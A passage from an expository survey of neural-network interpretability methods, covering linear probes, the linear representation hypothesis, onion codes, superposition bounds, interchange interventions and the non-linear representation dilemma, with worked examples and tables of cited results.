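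In the network trained with the penalty, the features formed an almost perfectly flat copy of the square. In the untrained network, they formed a curved surface, with the two numbers linearly readable along two of many directions. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so a penalty on large weights favors features with more variance along the directions from which the numbers are read.

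### Trained and untrained vision models

The researchers then tested DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels, on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. They made 10,000 images in each of two styles, one with a dolphin and a turtle and the other with two horses. The factors were the twelve position coordinates of the six figures.

They added two further measures. Twelve factors can explain at most the variance along the twelve directions in which the features vary most, so they divided reverse $R^2$ by this ceiling. Spectral concentration takes the same twelve directions and averages the fraction of variance along each that the factors explain. They also trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. The table gives the results for the model's 768-number summary of each image, with trained weights and with random ones:

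| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward $R^2$ | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse $R^2$ as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The untrained model gets much closer to the trained one on forward decoding than on any other test. Its forward score also depends heavily on the probe's penalty on large weights. With a fixed penalty, the untrained model scored 0.33 and the trained one 0.88. Tuning the penalty removed more than half of this apparent benefit of training.

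Transfer between styles was the strongest evidence that training had contributed something general. With features averaged over the whole image, the trained model's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the untrained model's fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap between them stayed about the same. But even after rescaling, probes on the summary vector explained only 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other. A later neuron with fixed weights would be similarly inaccurate, so the positions are much less explicit across both styles than within one.

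As a control, Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a linear probe on the raw colour values. It recovered the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.995, better than the probe on the trained model. The comparison with random weights shows that training made the positions easier to read, but it leaves out that they were easier to read from the pixels than from either network.

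The results also vary with the images and factors. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, training raised forward $R^2$ from 0.16 to 0.42 but lowered reverse $R^2$ from 0.61 to 0.09. On these images, the untrained model's features varied along only about two directions, and simple properties such as an object's position accounted for most of that variation. On another set of simple images, training appeared to lower reverse $R^2$ by 0.56 when the researchers coded cyclic factors as a sine and a cosine, but to raise it by 0.08 when they coded each as a single number.

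Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They also acknowledge a deeper limit: their tests are linear, so a network that encoded a factor faithfully along a curve would score low. Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors but not other kinds of structure, and high scores do not prove that a network is a linear world model.

These experiments show that a linear probe's success is weak evidence that a network has learned a variable or organised its activations around it, but not that the variable is hard to read. In the untrained simulation, a single neuron with the right weights could output either number, so by the readout argument both numbers are explicit there. Someone who finds this absurd is probably using "explicit" to mean something about learning or organisation as well as readability. Still, a variable that accounts for little of the variance is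 harder to read accurately, because the large weights needed to read it also amplify noise.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear standard would admit too little if networks stored information in forms that linear probes miss. Many researchers assume that this rarely happens. The linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it.

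Lee and colleagues found that researchers mean different things by the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, so one counterexample would refute it. The weak form covers only some features and is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply to any counterexample that they didn't mean that feature.

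Park and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, define the hypothesis through pairs such as "king" and "queen". They distinguish three claims: that the differences within all such pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector to the activations can change it. They unify the three claims, but only for a model's last layer.

Lee and colleagues propose that researchers state the hypothesis for a specific model, location in that model, feature and dataset. Work by Merullo and colleagues on language models shows why this is needed. A linear map captured the relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in the training text, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often.

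The proposal also separates the claim that a feature is linearly represented from the claim that the model uses it. A feature counts as linearly represented if a linear map predicts it within a stated tolerance. This condition is clear and testable, but an untrained network can meet it, as one did in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation.

### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known challenge to the strong hypothesis comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They argue that each circle is a single two-dimensional feature, because no rotation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together.

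To test whether models use the circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the cosine and sine of each day's angle. They then replaced the position on the circle with another day's and set everything else in the vector to its average. In early layers, this moved the model's answer towards the other day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did.

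These circles are counterexamples only if a linear representation must be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues agree that the circles lie in a flat subspace and are linear in that sense. The map they fitted for their interventions was a linear probe. As in the earlier example of an angle, a linear probe can recover the cosine and sine but not the angle as a single number.

A linear probe can also pick out any one day, because a straight line can cut one corner off a heptagon. It can separate the weekend from the other days, since Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, so if the activations contained only the circle, a linear probe could not detect whether a class held on those three days meets today. It might still succeed on real activations. If the average vectors for the seven days deviate even slightly from the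 plane of the circle, they can be in general position in six dimensions, and by Cover's count a flat boundary can then split them in every possible way.

A cosine and sine probe also returns an angle for activations that lie between two days, but it is doubtful that these angles mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activations towards the previous day, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the largest was about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

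They then used prompts that end just before the model names an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle, derived from early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states rather than a continuous scale. They warn that the days of the week may be a special case, because the concept has only seven values.

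### Onion codes

Small recurrent networks provide a clearer case of information that linear probes miss. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single vector called its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks with states of only 48 or 64 numbers repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

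The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they searched for subspaces they could swap between two sequences to change only the chosen tokens. This worked for the largest networks but never for the smallest. They then noticed that the small networks let in less and less of each successive token, and proposed that these networks encode a token's identity by direction and its position by size. They call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

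A single number is enough to show how such a code works. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and store them as

$$h = 4a + 2b + c.$$

The sign of $h$ gives $a$, because $2b + c$ is never larger than 3 in magnitude. But as $h$ increases from $-7$ to $7$, $b$ is negative for two values, positive for two, negative for two and positive for two, so no threshold on $h$ recovers it. A reader who has found $a$ can subtract $4a$, and the sign of the remainder gives $b$. The small networks similarly output the token with the largest scale, receive it back as input, and remove it from the state, so that the next token has the largest scale.

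To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one token by adding the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled according to position. The table gives the share of cases in which the network then produced the intended sequence:

| Size of the state | Swapping subspaces | Scaled differences |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

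Neither linear nor MLP probes could decode the whole sequence from the final state of the 64-number networks. A probe designed for onion codes, which removes one token at a time, decoded the sequences almost perfectly. A large enough MLP could in principle compute the same function, so the MLP probes' failure shows that the code was hard for them to learn.

The onion codes refute the strong hypothesis for these networks, but it is less clear that the linear standard misjudges them. The network needs several steps to reach the later tokens, so there is a good case for calling only the first token explicit in the final state. The finding also may not extend to large models. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they note that an onion code suits reading a sequence in order but does not allow access to an arbitrary position. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational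 Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable nonlinearly.

### Linear storage without linear readout

In the formula $h = 4a + 2b + c$, the state is a weighted sum of the variables, yet a weighted sum of the state cannot recover them all. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate these two properties. Features $z_1, \dots, z_m$ have a linear representation if the activations are a sum of fixed vectors $a_j$, each multiplied by its feature's value. They are linearly accessible if a linear probe $b_i$ can recover each one within some error $\epsilon$:

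$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j a_j, \qquad |b_i \cdot h - z_i| < \epsilon$$

Adding scaled token vectors changed the stored sequence as intended, so by this definition the onion codes are at least roughly linear representations that fail only on access.

The distinction matters for language models because they probably have more features than activations, an arrangement known as superposition. The vectors $a_j$ then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a probe for one feature also responds to others:

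$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The final sum is interference. It stays small if only a few features, say $k$ of the $m$, are active at once. Keeping the interference from each active feature below $\epsilon/k$ guarantees a total below $\epsilon$. Randomly chosen directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so $d$ has to grow roughly as $k^2$ to meet this bound.

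Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions can avoid this growth. Up to constants that depend on $\epsilon$, linear access requires at least $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ dimensions, and $k^2\log m$ are enough. Older results in compressed sensing show that a nonlinear decoder needs only about $k\log\frac{m}{k}$. Among the feature values that would produce the observed activations, the decoder picks those with the smallest total size, which favours solutions with few active features.

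*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a million features, 100 of them active at once. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, while a typical language model has 4,096. These figures leave out the unknown constants, so they show how the requirements grow but not what a real model can store.

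The bound also concerns probes that must work for every possible combination of active features. For most combinations, much of the interference cancels. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If all active features have equal strength, a hundred such overlaps with random signs add up to about 0.16, compared with 1 for the feature the probe is meant to detect, so a probe with a suitable threshold would seldom be wrong.

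The danger is greater when a probe is applied to combinations of features that were absent from its training data. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that a linear probe can be perfect on the combinations in its training data and fail on new ones. Ordinary held-out examples would not reveal the failure, because they contain the same combinations as the training data. It is not yet clear how often this happens in practice. On the small language model Pythia-70M, only one of the unsupervised methods they tested did better than probes on the raw activations.

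### One point on a scale

When a linear probe fails because of superposition, the next neuron could not easily read the information either. Garg and colleagues extended their lower bound to probes that classify with a threshold, so the bound also applies to a neuron. The nonlinear decoder succeeds by solving an optimisation problem for each input, which typically takes many iterations.

The counterexamples therefore differ widely in how much work they leave for a reader:

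| Target | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|
| Position in an untrained layer, if it is wide enough | Take one weighted sum |
| Whether today is Saturday, from the circle | Take one weighted sum and apply a threshold |
| Whether today is Monday, Wednesday or Friday, from the circle | Combine the outputs of a few such neurons |
| The third token in an onion code | Find and remove two tokens, then read the third |
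| Any combination of features in heavy superposition | Search for a combination with few active features that fits |

A linear probe separates the first two rows of this list from the rest. The targets in the later rows do take more work to recover, but the linear standard groups those that need a few extra neurons with those that need a search. Linearity therefore marks one point on a scale of difficulty, not the boundary of explicitness. Geiger and colleagues call linear decodability a decent heuristic for whether a later system can easily read something out, and the evidence supports this modest description.

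The two errors also call for different remedies. When a linear probe succeeds, a researcher who wants to credit the network should train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained network for comparison, and test the original probe on new conditions and combinations. When a linear probe fails, the researcher should try slightly stronger probes before concluding anything about the format.

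Li and colleagues' failure to decode audience expertise from Qwen3-0.6B needs careful interpretation. The activations almost certainly contain enough information to identify the intended reader, but linear probes alone cannot show whether extracting it would take one small nonlinear step or a long computation.

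## Whether intervening on a network removes the need for an assumption about format

A decoder shows what an experimenter can read from a state. To find out what the network uses, the experimenter can try changing the state and watching the output. If later layers use a variable, giving it a different value should change the network's behaviour in a predictable way. But to change one variable and leave the others alone, the experimenter has to know where in the activations that variable is, which is again a question about format.

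### Swapping one variable

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. An algorithm for the task could use two intermediate variables. Let $a$ be 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and let $b$ be the same for the second pair. The answer is yes if $a = b$.

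An interchange intervention runs a system on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another input, the source. Suppose both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source, so the algorithm answers yes to both inputs. If we run it on the base but take $a$ from the source, then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the algorithm answers no. A network that implements this algorithm should also answer no after the corresponding change to its activations.

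Suppose a network has a layer of two activations, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = b - a$, and answers yes when $h_2$ is 0. The base produces the activations (2, 0) and the source produces (0, 0).

| Copied from the source into the base | Resulting activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (0, 0) | Yes |
| $h_2$ | (2, 0) | Yes |
| Both activations | (0, 0) | Yes |
| $(h_1 - h_2)/2$, keeping $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ from the base | (1, 1) | No |

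Swapping neurons never gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, because neither neuron holds $a$ by itself. The last row works because it uses different coordinates:

$$\phi(h_1,h_2) = \left(\frac{h_1-h_2}{2},\ \frac{h_1+h_2}{2}\right) = (a,b)$$

The experimenter applies $\phi$, swaps the first coordinate and converts the result back into activations. A function like $\phi$ is called an alignment map. It is invertible, and it rewrites a layer's activations so that each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. This one rotates the activations by 45 degrees and rescales them.

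Real networks can behave similarly. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on hierarchical equality. No group of its neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation of the activation space revealed them. Researchers find such rotations by distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. They then measure intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps where the network's answer matches the algorithm's. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes, the rotation-based version computes a feature's value by projecting the activation vector onto a line. The method therefore assumes a linear format from the start.

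### Matching any algorithm to any network

The general definition of a match between a network and an algorithm does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
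- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, as language models almost certainly do.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector in that layer makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

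A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose the objects in hierarchical equality are single bits, giving 16 possible inputs, and some layer has different activations for each input. With the inputs numbered from 1 to 16, the alignment map sends the activations for input $n$ to the coordinates $(n, n)$. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first coordinate determines $a$, or any other variable that an algorithm might compute from the input.

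Replacing the first coordinate of a base $n$ with that of a source $m$ gives $(m, n)$. The network never produces any of the 240 such mixtures with $m \neq n$ on its own, so the experimenter can choose which activation vector the map's inverse assigns to each one. The experimenter works out what the algorithm would answer if its variable came from input $m$ and everything else from input $n$, then picks an activation vector that makes the network give that answer. A small enough change to an activation vector leaves the answer the same, so the experimenter can always pick an unused vector, which keeps the map invertible.

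Every swap now has the predicted effect, but only because the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes distinct activations for distinct inputs and the ability to output both yes and no. For algorithms with several variables, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer. The spare neuron in each layer preserves the information about earlier steps that later steps need.

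### Alignments with untrained networks

A proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could learn it from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained both rotations and more flexible maps on real networks. The flexible maps were nonlinear, reversible neural networks.

The first experiment used a three-layer network that solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, intervention accuracy for the variables $a$ and $b$ was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with the flexible maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The result with rotations alone might be taken as evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. In an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%, the most complex map reached over 80% in the best of five runs. These scores come from inputs that were not in the map's training data, so the map had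 not simply memorised them.

The researchers also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. If a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Swapping its value should make the model predict the other name.

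With flexible maps, intervention accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, even though none of them could do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task.

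Sutter and colleagues also tested a network whose algorithm was known. Its task was to decide, given three pairs of objects, whether the middle pair and at least one other pair match. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns true if either check succeeds. A second checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then returns true if both checks succeed. The two always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. They trained the network to hold the first algorithm's variables in particular neurons. Rotations gave a perfect score for that algorithm and about 75% for the other, while flexible maps almost eliminated the difference. With flexible maps, the network therefore appeared to use both algorithms, although it had been trained to use only the first.

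### The dilemma and its precedent

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If experimenters allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, such as the tokens in an onion code. But if they allow any map, they can find every variable in every network, so finding one doesn't distinguish that network from any other.

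The debate about probes had the same structure:

| | Unrestricted probe | Unrestricted alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| What the layer must provide | States that determine the target | A different state for each input, and access to every answer |
| What the function can do | Look up the target's value for each state | Look up the required answer for each mixture of states |
| What follows | Every recoverable variable is decodable | The network implements every algorithm for its task |
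| Usual restriction | Weighted sums | Rotations |

In both cases, the flexible function can perform the computation that the experimenter wants to attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues draw this parallel and add that researchers debating probes never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity.

Probing and intervening are no longer alike once the map is fixed, because an intervention sends the changed state through the rest of the network, while a probe bypasses it. No probe on the register could distinguish Wu's two systems, but swapping the stored bit between two runs would change the solutions only in the system that uses it. This test works because the experimenter already knows that the register holds the bit and needs no flexible map to find it.

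### Linear maps can also mislead

If we choose the first option in the dilemma and use linear maps, we miss some variables. Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*.

Suppose a language model has an activation $g$ that is $-1$ for a male subject and $+1$ for a female one, and that nothing later in the model reads. Another activation, $n$, makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative. For "the man" and "the woman", $n$ is $-1$. An experimenter chooses the linear map

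$$\phi(g,n) = (g,\ n-g).$$

For "the man", the coordinates are $(-1, 0)$. Replacing the first with the value from "the woman" gives $(1, 0)$. Adding the two coordinates gives back $n$, which is now $+1$, so the model predicts a plural verb. The subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses $g$. The connection comes from the map, because keeping its second coordinate, $n - g$, constant forces $n$ to change whenever $g$ does.

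Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever the inputs form groups that are tight enough and far enough apart along the first direction, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found a map that made gender appear to control verb number in the language model Pythia-1B.

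A false result is harder to recognise when the variable is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one might expect it to compute whether to carry a one. If it does, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Searching over rotations of the activations did not reveal such a variable. A slightly richer map, which can also apply any invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, did produce the predicted changes.

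Yet when the researchers removed both those dimensions from the activations, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The same separation could also be made to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do. The small drop in accuracy is not conclusive by itself, because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts. Together, though, these results are good evidence that the map had joined two unrelated directions. The model might still store a carry variable nonlinearly.

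### Generalisation as a reason to restrict maps

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Many philosophers responded by requiring the mapping to preserve causes and counterfactuals as well as sequences of states. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough, since the contrived maps give the correct result for every permitted swap.

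According to Geiger and colleagues, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations are allowed, where a translation is a way of redescribing the system's states before grouping them into variables. They are willing to allow even contrived translations, because these could in principle be used to control the system. But they hold that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

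A circuit for hierarchical equality illustrates the difference. It stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but never separately computes whether the second pair matches. You can recover that fact from the two stored values, since the second pair matches exactly when those values are equal. A complicated translation therefore turns this circuit into one that compares each pair separately. Most people would still hesitate to say that the original circuit represents whether the second pair matches.

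Geiger and colleagues trace this hesitation to what we usually want from explanations, which is to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after further learning. If a child who solves the task with shapes and faces has learned to compare each pair and then compare the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. The prediction is reliable only if the child's way of storing the comparison also handles arrows. Maps that follow a system's own way of storing things are more likely to support such predictions than maps built around a list of cases. Geiger and colleagues think this partly justifies linear maps, but expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system and task.

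Sutter and colleagues also regard the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Their experiments give some support for using generalisation as a test. When the training and test sentences used different names, even flexible maps failed on an untrained Pythia model, but on the trained model they remained perfect and rotations still did reasonably well. The earlier success with the untrained model therefore probably depended on the particular names.

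However, generalisation cannot fully replace a restriction on maps. The flexible maps that matched a network to both algorithms for the three-pair task also succeeded on new inputs of the same kind. A stricter test needs inputs that differ in some relevant way, as new names do, and the experimenter has to decide which differences matter. A map may also generalise because it has learned a general rule that the network does not use. For example, in the untrained network for hierarchical equality, the map itself may have learned to compare the objects.

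Causal evidence therefore depends on an assumed standard of format. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this unusually clear by including linear maps of limited size in its definition of a representation. Other studies make a similar assumption by searching only among rotations. The standard need not be linear, but without some limit on the map, a successful intervention shows little more than that the layer kept different inputs distinguishable and could still influence the output.

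Even a sound causal result would not show that a variable is explicit, because a network can use information that it needs several steps to recover, such as the later tokens in an onion code.
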